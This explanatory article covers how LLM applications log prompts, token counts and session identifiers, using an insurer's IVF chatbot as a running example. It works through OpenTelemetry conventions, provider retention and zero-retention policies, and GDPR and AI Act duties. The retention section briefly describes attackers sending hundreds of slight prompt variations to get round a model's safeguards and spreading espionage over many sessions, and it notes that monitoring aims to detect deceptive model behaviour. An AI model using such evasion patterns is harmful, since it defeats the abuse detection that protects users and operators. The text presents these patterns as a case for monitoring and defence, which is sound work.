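# Logging prompts, token usage and session identifiers in LLM applications: monitoring value and privacy requirements

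## What an LLM application records, and who keeps it

An LLM application is software that sends its users' text to a large language model (LLM), a program trained on huge amounts of writing, and shows them the model's response. Customer-service chatbots and coding assistants are common examples. Like nearly all software, these applications write logs, which are dated records of what the program did at each step. Engineers use the logs to find faults. Finance departments use them to explain the bill, because model providers usually charge by the token, a unit of text that is often a word or part of one. People who work on safety use them to learn how a model behaves in public use.

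A chatbot's logs can hold whatever a person typed, such as a symptom, an argument with an employer or a draft contract, whereas an ordinary website's logs hold mostly page addresses and times. The organisation that runs the product, its operator, therefore has to decide how much to record. It helps to divide each record into content and metadata. Content is the text of the prompt (everything sent to the model, including instructions and earlier turns) and the response, and storing it is called content logging. Metadata is everything else the operator stores about a call to the model, including the model's name, the time, token counts, cost, errors and identifiers.

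Other companies handle the same text along the way, and each of them makes its own decision about keeping it.

### The path of one message

Suppose a customer asks a health insurer's chat assistant, "Would my plan pay for a second round of IVF?" The message travels as follows.

1. The customer's browser sends it to the insurer's server. The server adds standing instructions for the model and the conversation so far. It will probably save the conversation so that the customer can come back to it, and it may write a log entry as well.
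2. Many companies route their model traffic through a gateway, a relay that can apply spending limits and choose between models. The whole request passes through, so the gateway can store the whole request. If another firm hosts the gateway, that firm may have a copy.
3. The server, the gateway or both may report to an observability tool, which gathers logs and timings from many programs and displays them to engineers. This too is often another company's service.
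4. The model provider, the company that runs the model, receives the prompt and may keep it for some weeks to look for abuse.
5. Instead of answering at once, the model asks for a tool, here a look-up of the customer's policy. The insurer's server runs the look-up against a database that has logs of its own.
6. The server sends the model a second prompt containing the history and the result of the look-up, and the answer travels back along the same path.

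One question has produced two model calls, and the insurer, a gateway firm, an observability firm and the model provider may now hold copies. Tools can add to this list. Some providers let the model contact a remote tool server directly, and OpenAI warns its business customers that data sent this way falls under the retention policy of whoever runs the server.

Each party's position in the system determines what it can record. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, writes for TrueFoundry, which sells gateways, but acknowledges their limits. A gateway can log models, timings, token use and costs for every call that passes through it, without extra work from each application team. It does not record planning, document searches or tool runs inside the application, or calls that bypass it.

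### One record, field by field

Makers of logging software at first used their own names for these fields. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for software logs and timings, is writing a set of shared field names for generative AI. The record below follows OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, with invented values for the insurer's first call to the model and the policy look-up after it. "Opt-in" means a logging library should leave the field out unless someone switches it on.

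| Field | Example | Kind | Status in OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start time and duration | 09:14:07, 2.8 seconds | Metadata | Part of the span's timing |
| Operation | chat | Metadata | Required |
| Model requested, model that answered | model-a, model-a-september | Metadata | Requested model required if available; answering model recommended |
| Input tokens | 1,840, of which 1,500 from a cache | Metadata | Recommended |
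| Output tokens | 46 | Metadata | Recommended |
| Error type | none | Metadata | Required if the call failed |
| Reason the model stopped | tool call | Metadata | Recommended |
| Session identifier | conv_7f3a | Metadata | Required when available |
| User identifier | customer_20418 | Metadata | Absent from the list; the operator adds it |
| Standing instructions | "You answer questions about cover..." | Content | Opt-in |
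| Prompt | The conversation, ending in the IVF question | Content | Opt-in |
| Response | A request to look up the policy | Content | Opt-in |
| Tool name | lookup_policy | Metadata | Recommended |
| Tool arguments and result | Policy number; "one cycle covered, used in March" | Content | Opt-in |

The question is ten words long, but the call used 1,840 input tokens because the server also sends the insurer's instructions and the earlier turns with every call. (In OpenTelemetry, this total should include cached tokens, i.e. text the provider has kept ready from an earlier request.) If the operator logs full prompts, a sentence typed in the first turn also appears in the stored prompts of later turns, and the operator has to find every copy to delete it. The result of the policy look-up reappears too, because the model has to read it before it can answer. An operator that logs full prompts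 therefore still stores tool results, even if it switches off the separate field for them.

The session identifier, also called a conversation identifier, is a code that links the calls of one conversation. Logging libraries should record it when it is available, e.g. when the software framework manages the chat history. Programmers who manage the history themselves have to add the identifier. Without it, the insurer can't easily tell that a customer asked the same thing four times before giving up.

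A field labelled as metadata can be revealing even if it contains none of the user's words. A tool named lookup_fertility_cover, for example, would show what the conversation was about. OpenTelemetry makes the list of documents retrieved by a search an opt-in field, even though each entry need contain only a document's identifier and a relevance score.

### Spans, traces and the default for content

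A span records one timed step, such as a model call or a tool call. A trace records one whole request through the system, with all its spans. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, a walkthrough that uses the Copilot coding assistant, shows a trace as a tree, with one span for the whole agent at the top and a span beneath it for each model call and tool run. The walkthrough starts with an assistant that took 45 seconds to answer a simple question. The model or a tool may have been slow, or the program may have been stuck retrying. The order and length of the spans can usually show which of these happened without any text from the conversation, but they don't help explain a wrong answer.

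OpenTelemetry tells libraries not to record instructions, user messages or model outputs by default, citing the cost of storing large texts, regulation, and the need to grant access to operational data and user data separately. For example, an engineer on call for an insurer's application needs its timings but doesn't need to read about anyone's IVF. If the same span holds both, anyone with access to the timings can also read the messages.

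Operators can keep the default and record no content. They can also put the content on the spans, which OpenTelemetry considers suitable where volumes are manageable and either no privacy rules apply or the storage complies with them, for instance in a test environment. For production systems with large volumes or sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere, under separate access controls, and leaving only a reference to it on the span.

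Many operators keep only a sample of their traces to save money. When conversation text is stored externally, though, OpenTelemetry advises libraries to pass it to the operator's upload routine whether or not the trace is in the sample. An operator that keeps one trace in a hundred could therefore be storing every conversation without realizing it, unless its upload routine also samples.

Content capture is off by default, but in Copilot a single setting turns it on. OpenTelemetry's own walkthrough includes turning it on, because full prompts and tool results are useful in debugging.

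These conventions are still unfinished. The database company Greptime (2026) traced the changes from version 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 changed how libraries record chat history and renamed the provider field, version 1.40 added counts for cached tokens, and version 1.41 added reasoning tokens. In June 2026 the project moved the generative AI conventions to their own repository, and OpenTelemetry's notice *Moved* now directs readers there. On 21 August 2026, Wang found that the conventions still had the status "Development" and that the new repository had no official release.

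OpenTelemetry's guidance is that libraries built on version 1.36 or earlier should keep producing the old fields unless the operator opts in to the new ones. Two parts of one product can therefore record the same provider under different field names, and a dashboard that queries only one will undercount without showing an error.

GitLab, which runs a platform for storing and building software, makes the same default a rule for its own AI features. *LLM logging*, a guide for the company's programmers, states that user inputs and complete prompts with user data "must not be logged unless explicitly permitted". Programmers use a logging function that takes the event name and component as required fields and the prompt as an optional one. On GitLab's hosted service, the function checks whether a switch called expanded_ai_logging is on for the current user; on installations that customers run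 themselves, it checks a setting for the whole installation. If the switch or setting is off, the function still logs the event but leaves out the optional fields.

With this arrangement, engineers can still see every event, and on the hosted service permission can be limited to one user whose problem someone is investigating. But it depends on programmers classifying the fields correctly. If an error message quotes the user's input and someone marks it as required, that input will be logged even without permission. This is presumably why GitLab's sample code passes cleaned versions of both the error message and the prompt.

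### What monitoring is for

How much content an operator needs to record depends on what it wants to find out. Rao, Keller and colleagues sorted the purposes of monitoring into six categories in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4.

They drafted a set of categories from 23 papers, with some suggestions from three language models. In April and May 2025 they held three online workshops, one with 33 federal staff, one with 26 outside specialists and one with 157 attendees. They report about 200 external experts and more than 250 participants overall, but the attendance they list adds up to 216. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' statements by theme, while the set of papers grew to 87. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes. The study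 carefully documents what practitioners worry about but does not measure how well any kind of monitoring works.

Rao and colleagues do not assign log fields to their categories. The last column below is an inference from their definitions.

| Category | Question | Fields it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Model version, errors and reasons for stopping as crude signs; prompts and responses, or grades of them, to tell whether answers are right |
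| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Times, durations, errors and token counts for every span |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and of high quality? | Session identifiers and user feedback; conversation text to explain them |
| Security | Is the system safe from attack and misuse? | Prompts, responses and tool calls, with session and user identifiers to link requests |
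| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and rules? | Varies with the rule; times and model versions for some, text for breaches of the terms of use |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Topics and outcomes across many users, plus evidence from outside the logs |

Only operational monitoring works well with metadata alone. Along with compliance, it was among the categories that drew fewer statements in the workshops and the literature. That may be because engineers had tools for it long before language models. Participants did complain that logs were scattered over many machines, which makes it hard to assemble a trace. But much of what practitioners find difficult concerns the quality of answers, the intentions of users and the detection of deceptive behaviour, all of which require a person or a program to read the text.

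Rao and colleagues list the risk that monitoring may infringe security and privacy as a barrier common to all six categories. One participant asked whether reviewing logs "in a privacy preserving manner" could show if a system was reliable. Another said it was difficult to make a system transparent without invading its users' privacy. A third wanted to know who was using a system, such as children or doctors, because that changes the stakes. The study records this as a gap in knowledge that operators would have to fill without collecting identifying information.

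The literature reviewed in the study adds two specific obstacles. Chan and colleagues, writing on AI agents, warn that an identifier that reveals nothing by itself may still let a third party recognise a user once the timestamps and details of the activity are known. Pratt and Tanjaya note that activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot lawfully share without consent, and that promises to business customers can also block sharing. These limits on sharing affect outside researchers more than the operator, who already has the records. The study supports the claim that the conflict between monitoring and privacy is widely felt, but it has no figures on how often privacy concerns have stopped anyone from monitoring, so it gives little indication of the size of the conflict.

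### How long providers keep prompts and responses

An operator can set its own logging policy, but its contract with the model provider sets the retention period, which is how long the provider keeps a record before deleting it. The table gives the main retention periods for OpenAI and Anthropic. The periods for business customers come from OpenAI's guide for developers and Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, and those for individual users come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. The API is the interface through which an operator's software calls the model.

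| Data | Retention period |
|---|---|
| OpenAI API: abuse monitoring logs, which may hold prompts, responses and classifier results | Up to 30 days by default |
| OpenAI API: responses stored through its Responses interface | At least 30 days by default |
| OpenAI API: stored conversations and threads | Until the customer deletes them |
| Anthropic API: prompts and responses | Deleted within 30 days, with exceptions |
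| Claude for individuals: chats | Out of back-end storage within 30 days of the user deleting them |
| Claude for individuals: chats the user lets Anthropic use for training | Up to 5 years, in de-identified form |
| Claude, business and individual: chats flagged as breaking the usage policy | Text up to 2 years, classifier scores up to 7 |
| Claude, business and individual: data sent with feedback, such as a thumbs-down | 5 years |

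According to OpenAI's entry in Slack's app directory, after an individual ChatGPT user's deletion request is completed, OpenAI typically schedules permanent deletion within about 30 days, unless it must keep the data for legal or security reasons.

Conversations are commonly kept for 30 days, but a given conversation may last much longer. If a user presses the thumbs-down button on an answer, a chat that might have been deleted within a month is kept for five years. Anthropic can keep its assessment of a flagged conversation for up to five years after deleting the text.

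Anthropic's statements about its API also conflict. Under its policy for business customers, Anthropic deletes prompts and responses within 30 days. Its technical guide, *API and data retention*, states that the company does not retain conversation content by default, except for certain models. Both documents are current, so an operator writing a privacy notice would be prudent to assume that content is kept for up to 30 days unless its own contract is stricter.

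Workplace products have different retention periods. Anthropic lets customers on its Enterprise plan set a retention period for chats, with a minimum of 30 days. Transcripts of sessions on employees' own machines, which companies can retrieve through Anthropic's Compliance API, are kept for six years by default, unless the company has set a finite period of its own. Six years is a long time to keep the full text of an employee's work with an assistant.

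Google may also log prompts to detect abuse, and customers who want none of their data retained must take specific steps, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*. In documentation from 2025, Google Cloud limited this logging to customers on its standard terms without an invoiced billing account, and let them apply for an exemption. Logged prompts were stored for up to 30 days, according to a copy of the older documentation, though the terms may have changed since.

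### What "zero data retention" leaves out

Business customers with stricter needs can ask Anthropic or OpenAI for zero data retention, though neither grants it automatically. Anthropic defines this as not storing prompts or responses at rest after returning the answer. Under its version, OpenAI keeps customer content out of its abuse monitoring logs and overrides any request to store a response through its two main text interfaces. OpenAI also offers a weaker option, Modified Abuse Monitoring, which keeps content out of the abuse logs but still lets customers store responses through those interfaces.

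The arrangement is narrower than its name. Text, or information about text, can survive in several places.

- Some features cannot work without storage. Anthropic keeps batch jobs for 29 days, data from its code-execution containers for up to 30, and uploaded files until they expire or the customer deletes them. It does not block these features for customers with zero retention, so a programmer who calls one steps outside the arrangement, perhaps without noticing. At OpenAI, too, ineligible features may go on storing data.
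- Both companies make exceptions for suspected abuse. Anthropic may keep flagged prompts and responses for up to two years. OpenAI keeps images that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review. It also reserves the right, after written notice, to withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks.
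- Results of automated checks can remain when the text has gone. Anthropic retains its safety classifier results even for customers with a zero-retention agreement.
- Temporary copies exist for speed and convenience. OpenAI may hold an encrypted, processed form of a prompt on its machines for up to 24 hours. In Google Cloud's *Vertex AI and zero data retention*, the company tells customers to leave one optional feature off, because reconnecting to a live session requires up to 24 hours of stored prompts and outputs.
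- Coverage follows the account. If a developer signs in to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, with a personal account, Anthropic does not apply the employer's arrangement to that session.

The provider's retention promise covers only its own copy of a message, not the copies held by other parties that handle it. The insurer with a zero-retention contract can still have the IVF question in its own database, at its gateway firm and in its observability tool. Anthropic offers a test version of a feature that exports spans to a monitoring service the customer chooses, and notes that the service's own retention rules apply after delivery.

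Zero retention now also depends on the model. Since 9 June 2026, under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic has kept prompts and responses from its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers who previously had zero retention. The covered models now range from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to version 5.2 of each, and Anthropic allows exceptions only by express authorisation. The same rule applies through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, but the text stays with the cloud company. The consultancy IntuitionLabs reports that Google has its own mandatory-retention tier for certain "Advanced AI" models.

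Anthropic argues that some attacks are visible only across many requests. Someone trying to get around a model's safeguards may send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, each unremarkable alone, and an espionage campaign may spread its work over many sessions. A check that discards each request after processing it cannot detect these patterns. To limit the intrusion on privacy, Anthropic bars its staff from reading the stored text by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open it through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and a log that they cannot alter records every access.

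In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, published on 19 August 2026, OpenAI agreed that serious risks may become visible only over several interactions, but objected that compulsory retention by the provider conflicts with many customers' security obligations and with promises they have made to the people they serve. Its alternative, Private Safety Processing, uses automated systems to look for patterns across related requests while the text stays in storage that the customer controls. OpenAI receives the category and severity of an alert, but none of the text.

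Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about whether a person at the provider ever needs to read a conversation to tell an attack from legitimate work. Anthropic assumes that this will sometimes be necessary. OpenAI lets customers decide whether to share the text when they contest a decision or help with an investigation. This works for honest customers who are wrongly accused, but dishonest customers have little reason to cooperate. When OpenAI announced the system, it was still testing it with early customers and gave no figures on how much misuse it catches. OpenAI now lists the system as an option for customers who set up the required storage and keep the conversations themselves, with zero retention at OpenAI.

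## What privacy and AI law require of these records

Two European Union laws most directly affect how long an operator keeps its logs. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what organisations may collect about people and how long they may hold it. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require some organisations to keep logs for at least six months. *EU AI Act* (Fazlioglu, 2026), written for the privacy association IAPP, compares the two laws and finds many overlaps, but also some tension and inconsistency. The AI Act is a product safety law and treats a log mainly as evidence about a machine, whereas the GDPR protects a fundamental right and treats the same log as information about a person.

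### The GDPR applied to a prompt log

The GDPR covers personal data, which is information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Suppose the health insurer from the IVF example operates in the EU. Its log ties the question to customer_20418, so the log is personal data. Because the insurer decides why and how to keep the log, it is the controller, the party with most of the duties.

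Article 5 contains the principles that matter most for logs. One of them, purpose limitation, requires the insurer to specify its purposes when it collects the data and allows later reuse only for compatible purposes. Finding faults in the assistant is a specific purpose, but keeping transcripts in case they prove useful is not. To train a model on transcripts it kept for debugging, the insurer has to show that training is compatible with that purpose or find a separate justification.

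Data minimisation limits the log to what each purpose needs. An engineer looking into a wrong answer may need text only from the customer who complained. GitLab's per-user switch allows this kind of access. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, lists practical measures in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). They include mapping the data, setting precise criteria for collection, filtering out some categories beforehand, and running pattern-based filters or substituting synthetic data afterwards. The guidelines are written for companies that gather training data from websites, but most of the measures would work equally well on a prompt log.

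The GDPR's storage limitation principle requires operators to keep personal data in identifiable form no longer than their purposes require, but it doesn't set a number of days. The 30-day retention period common among model providers is company policy, and an operator that copies it must still justify why its own purposes need that long.

Every use also needs a legal basis under Article 6. Saving a conversation so that the customer can return to it may be necessary for the insurer's contract with that customer. For debugging and abuse detection, a private company will more often rely on legitimate interest. Under the EDPB's scraping guidelines, this basis requires three things: the company pursues a legitimate interest, it needs the personal data to do so, and the interests and rights of the people concerned do not take precedence. Full-text logging is most likely to fail the second condition,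 necessity, because an operator that could have found the fault from error codes did not need the conversation.

The IVF question raises a further obstacle because it reveals something about the customer's health. Article 9 prohibits processing health data unless an exemption applies, such as explicit consent, and legitimate interest is not one of the exemptions. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), which the EDPB cites in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), the EU's Court of Justice held that a dataset mixing sensitive and ordinary data counts as sensitive if the controller cannot process the parts separately. A chat log in which anyone may mention an illness therefore counts as sensitive, even if most conversations are harmless, unless the operator can reliably separate the entries.

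Customers also have rights over the log. When the insurer collects their data, it must tell them what the data is for, who will receive it and how long it will be kept. A customer can ask for a copy under Article 15 or for erasure under Article 17, and the insurer normally has a month to respond. Responding is harder with an LLM log than with a customer file, because one sentence may recur in later prompts and in other firms' systems. If the log contains only session codes and the insurer can't tell whose they are, under Article 11 it doesn't have to collect names just to answer such requests. But a customer who can supply the code can still exercise these rights.

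Customers also write about other people. A prompt about a colleague's drinking is personal data about that colleague, even if they have never used the product or read its privacy notice. The GDPR doesn't require a controller to notify such people individually where that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, but it still covers their data.

Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk, and Article 35 requires an impact assessment before any processing likely to create a high risk, which includes the large-scale use of health data. An insurer that logs full conversations would almost certainly need one. *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (Barberá, 2025) offers a method for finding the risks in an LLM system, rating their probability and severity, and choosing countermeasures. One of its three worked examples is a chatbot that answers customers' queries. The EDPB commissioned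 and published the work, but the views are Barberá's own. Barberá presents it as an aid to the formal impact assessment, not a replacement.

An outside observability firm that stores the insurer's traces on the insurer's instructions is a processor. The two need a contract under Article 28 that holds the firm to those instructions and requires it to return or delete the data when the service ends. If the firm also uses the traces for its own purposes, such as improving its product, it becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis. A model provider may be both a processor and a controller. It acts for the operator when it answers a prompt, but it arguably decides the purpose itself when it keeps the prompt for weeks to enforce its own usage policy.

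### Pseudonymised, anonymous, and for whom

Data in which codes replace names is still personal data under the GDPR for anyone who can turn the codes back into names. The GDPR calls this pseudonymised data, and many operators use it hoping that the regulation will no longer apply. Until recently, it was less clear whether pseudonymised data is also personal data for a recipient who can't reverse the codes.

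The Court of Justice considered this question in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular to comment on whether it should compensate them. It passed some of the comments, identified only by codes, to the consultancy Deloitte, which was carrying out a valuation. Several people complained that the SRB had never told them it would share data with Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed with them, but the General Court annulled its decision in 2023.

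On 4 September 2025 the Court of Justice set that judgment aside. Its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), gives three findings, all of which carry over to prompt logs. (The case arose under the data protection regulation for EU institutions, but the EDPB applies the ruling to the GDPR.)

- A personal opinion relates to its author, because it expresses that person's thinking. The EDPS did not have to examine the content, purpose or effect of the comments to establish this. Many prompts are opinions in this sense, and most of the rest describe the writer's situation.
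- Pseudonymised data is not personal data in every case and for every person. If the codes effectively prevent a recipient from identifying anyone, the data may not be personal for that recipient.
- The duty to inform people depends on the controller's position when it collects the data. The SRB could identify the commenters at that point, so it had to tell them about Deloitte, whatever Deloitte could or couldn't work out.

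By the same reasoning, the insurer has to disclose its gateway and observability firms, at least by category, even if it sends them only codes. According to the official notice, *Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the Court sent the case back to the General Court, so it is not over.

The second finding would not exempt most outside logging firms from the GDPR under the EDPB's draft anonymisation guidelines, even though these firms often receive codes without the means to reverse them. The EDPB adopted the draft for public consultation on 7 July 2026. Where one firm processes data on behalf of another, the EDPB assesses identifiability from the controller's side for both. For example, if a retailer sends extracts of customer records to an agency for analysis, the agency is handling personal data because the retailer can identify the customers. By contrast, an independent research institute that receives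 coded patient records from a hospital, and decides for itself what to do with them, is assessed from its own perspective. The EDPB argues that controllers could otherwise avoid the GDPR's protections by outsourcing. The reasoning is strong, but the passage is the EDPB's own extension of the law and part of a draft, and firms that sell logging services have good reason to contest it.

### The EDPB's three tests

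The draft replaces guidance from 2014. The EDPB considers a person identified if they can be distinguished from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, even without a name. The chance of identification must be insignificant in practice, though it need not be zero. A controller may disregard methods of identification that are impossible or disproportionately laborious. It may also disregard illegal methods, unless somebody is reasonably likely to use them anyway. A contractual promise not to re-identify anyone does not count as a legal prohibition, and the EDPB warns against assuming that nobody would want to try.

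The controller then puts the data through three tests.

1. **No Record Isolation.** The data must not contain a combination of values that is unique to one individual. A "record" here means everything in the dataset known to relate to the same person, so it may cover many rows.
2. **No Linkage.** This test concerns matching a record with information about the same person held elsewhere. Data is likely to pass if nobody has recorded it anywhere else and it doesn't correlate with similar information about the person from other settings.
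3. **No Inference.** Nobody should be able to draw a conclusion from the data that is both specific and meaningful. A conclusion is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. It is meaningful if it could affect that person's rights or interests, relies on the data, and was not available from general knowledge.

For the third test, the EDPB gives a way to check whether a conclusion relies on someone's data. Suppose a reader of an anonymised release can infer something about John Smith. The check compares this release with one produced by the same anonymisation process after removing everything about Smith from the original dataset. If the reader could infer the same thing just as well from the second release, the inference comes from a pattern in the population, and the actual release has not exposed Smith. If the inference works only with the actual release, it depends on Smith's own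 record. For example, a finding that customers in their late thirties often ask about IVF would let a reader guess something about a 38-year-old customer, but the guess would be the same if that customer had never opened the chat.

Data that passes all three tests can safely be treated as anonymous, and further analysis may still show that data failing one of them is anonymous too. That analysis can consider what each party with access is actually able to do. A controller who prefers a simpler procedure may ignore differences between parties and ask only whether anyone could identify a person from the data, but will then treat some anonymous data as personal.

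### A transcript, a row of counts and a daily total

The EDPB does not apply the tests to LLM logs. The assessments below are inferences from its definitions and examples.

| Record | Isolation | Linkage | Inference | For the insurer | For an independent recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript without the customer's name | Fails | Usually fails | Fails | Personal | Usually personal |
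| Token counts and times with a session identifier | Usually fails | Fails for the insurer | Depends on what else the reader has | Pseudonymised, so personal | Possibly anonymous |
| Total tokens used in a day | Passes | Passes | Passes, except with very small groups or overlapping totals | Anonymous | Anonymous |

The insurer already knows whose account the conversation belongs to, so it hardly needs to apply the three tests to the transcript. A long conversation is almost certainly unique, and an outsider could match details such as a town, a clinic and the month of a treatment with other sources. The text also states facts about the customer. A one-line question about opening hours would probably pass all three tests by itself. But the EDPB treats a dataset as personal if even one person in it remains identifiable, unless the controller handles the parts separately. Without that separation,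 a few revealing conversations bring the whole log under the GDPR.

The row of token counts is the hardest of the three to classify. It might read "09:14:07, 1,840 tokens in, 46 out, conv_7f3a". The insurer can look up conv_7f3a in its conversation database and find the customer, so the row is pseudonymised personal data for the insurer and for an observability firm acting as its processor. It may remain so even after the conversation is deleted, because a web server log with the same time and the customer's IP address could still identify the customer.

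An independent researcher who receives only these rows would need other information to learn whose they are, even though exact times and counts probably make each session's rows unique. Knowing that a particular colleague was using the assistant at 09:14 could be enough. Someone could also illegally obtain both the rows and the insurer's conversation database. In one of the EDPB's examples, a media company shares data that is anonymous for the public authority receiving it. The data is not anonymous for hackers who intercept it, because the company's security is outdated and they could probably also steal the file that reveals the names. An insurer that shares token counts would therefore have to consider how well it protects its conversation database.

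How long an identifier lasts also matters. In another of the EDPB's examples, an advertising firm receives a code for each device, but no names, and uses the code to follow people across websites and choose their adverts. The people are identifiable because the firm singles them out and treats them differently. A user identifier that persists for months resembles that code much more than a session identifier that lasts for one conversation does.

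Operational data can also relate to a person without describing them. The EDPB gives the example of location data that a taxi company collects to plan routes but that also shows when drivers take their breaks. Similarly, an employer that logs each employee's token use to control costs also has a record of when and how much each of them used the assistant.

A daily total across thousands of customers contains no individual's record. Totals risk revealing an individual's data when the group is small or when someone can subtract one total from another. The EDPB describes a company whose six engineers earn €550,000 in total, while an internal report shows that five of them together earn €480,000. Anyone with both figures can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. A dashboard that shows token totals for a department and for all but one of its members would likewise reveal the remaining person's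 usage.

Anonymising a log is itself a use of personal data, so it needs a legal basis and, for health data, an Article 9 exemption. The EDPB presumes that the basis and exemption for the original logging also cover the anonymisation if it is part of the same activity and serves the same purposes. A controller relying on legitimate interest has a stronger case if it anonymises the data immediately and deletes the original. Making an anonymous copy while keeping the original does not help the controller comply with storage limitation.

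In its draft, the EDPB also tells controllers not to describe the result with words such as "anonymous" or "de-identified" if individuals are still identifiable. Anthropic uses "de-identified" for the consumer chats it keeps for training. If the draft becomes final unchanged, a company using that word would have to be able to show that nobody could identify the users.

### The duty to keep logs

The AI Act, by contrast, requires logging, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. The first group of these is systems for uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, education, credit scoring, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. The second is products, or safety components of products, covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. A model that helps to set health insurance premiums is in the first group, but an assistant that explains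 a private insurer's policies is probably in neither. Most customer-service chatbots and coding assistants therefore fall outside these logging rules.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the system must be able to record events relevant to identifying when it may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, helping its provider monitor it once it is on the market, and helping the organisation using it monitor its operation. The European Commission's *Recital 71* connects these logs with the information authorities need to assess whether a system complies.

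Providers and deployers must both keep logs. Under the definitions reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a "provider" is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. It is often not the company that runs the underlying language model. A "deployer" uses the system under its own authority. An insurer that builds its own pricing tool would be both. Article 19, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 19*, requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs that are under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, sets the same minimum for deployers. Both provisions apply unless other EU or national law, "in particular" data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial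 institutions with governance duties under EU financial services law keep the logs with their other regulatory records.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start for the Annex III systems on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It was published in the Official Journal on 24 July. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because of the product. Legislators cited delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. They left the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26 unchanged.

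Some systems will have longer to comply. A system already on the market before its date falls under the rules only once its design changes significantly, although systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. This exemption may be hard to apply to LLM products, because their operators replace the underlying model every few months and the regulation does not specify whether that is a significant change in design. The Commission must also specify by 2 August 2027 where equivalent rules in product law allow it to limit certain AI Act duties for high-risk products. These may include the duties in Articles 12 and 19, but not a deployer's duty under Article 26.

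When the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for the Act, investigates a company under its supervision, the text in the Official Journal of the European Union also allows it to order the company to retain all data and documents the Office considers necessary to assess compliance. Such an order could cover prompts that the company would otherwise have deleted.

### Recording an event without keeping the prompt

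Article 12 refers to "events" and doesn't require every high-risk system to store all its inputs. It lists minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which reference database the system searched, and who verified the result. The only inputs they must include are those that led to a match.

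For a language model that screens job applications, an event log could contain the time, the model and instruction versions, a reference number for the application, the score, any error or warning, and the name of the person who reviewed the result. The application itself would stay in the recruitment file, which would have its own access rules and retention period. Investigators could use the reference number to find it. OpenTelemetry recommends a similar arrangement for production systems.

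A record of events alone may still not be enough. If applicants complain that the system marks down people who mention a disability, scores and timestamps won't show whether they are right. Without the recruitment files, nobody can reconstruct what the model read. Deployers must also monitor the system and, if they have reason to think it presents a risk, alert its provider and the authorities and stop using it. For a language model, some of these risks are visible only in the text. This is a good argument for keeping some text, especially from flagged cases and samples, but it rests on what deployers need for monitoring rather than on the wording of Article 12.

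An operator that logs complete prompts may have to keep them for at least six months. Articles 19 and 26(6) cover the logs that the system generates automatically, which on a literal reading includes any prompts in those logs. On a narrower reading, the six-month minimum applies only to entries that serve the three aims of Article 12. The narrower reading fits data minimisation better, but an operator can avoid the question by storing text separately from the event log.

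### Where the two laws conflict

The AI Act's "at least six months" and the GDPR's "no longer than necessary" mostly do not conflict. The six-month minimum does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise, and the Digital Omnibus restated that the AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, apart from a few specific provisions. The GDPR accepts a legal obligation as a basis for processing and as a ground for refusing erasure, so an operator can rely on the AI Act to keep event records for six months. *AI logging under the EU AI Act*, published by the German privacy site datenschutz-notizen, calls the six months a "legal baseline" for retention schedules, which is reasonable for event records.

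The baseline should not be extended to every prompt. The EDPB dealt with a similar problem in *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026). The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to protect minors. The EDPB accepts that this duty can justify processing personal data if the platform can demonstrate that the processing is necessary and proportionate. But it considers that a platform should not permanently store a user's age or age range on the basis of this duty alone. If the EDPB took the same approach to the AI Act, a duty to record events would not by itself justify archiving conversations.

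The conflict is more serious for sensitive data. A legal obligation satisfies Article 6 of the GDPR but not Article 9, which requires a separate exemption. The AI Act's logging articles don't provide one, so for ordinary logging of health data in a high-risk system, the operator has to find an exemption in the GDPR or in national law. Article 4a, which the Digital Omnibus added to the AI Act, lets providers and deployers use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be inadequate for the task, no other party may have access, and the organisation must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. An operator that stores transcripts in an outside observability tool could have trouble meeting the access condition.

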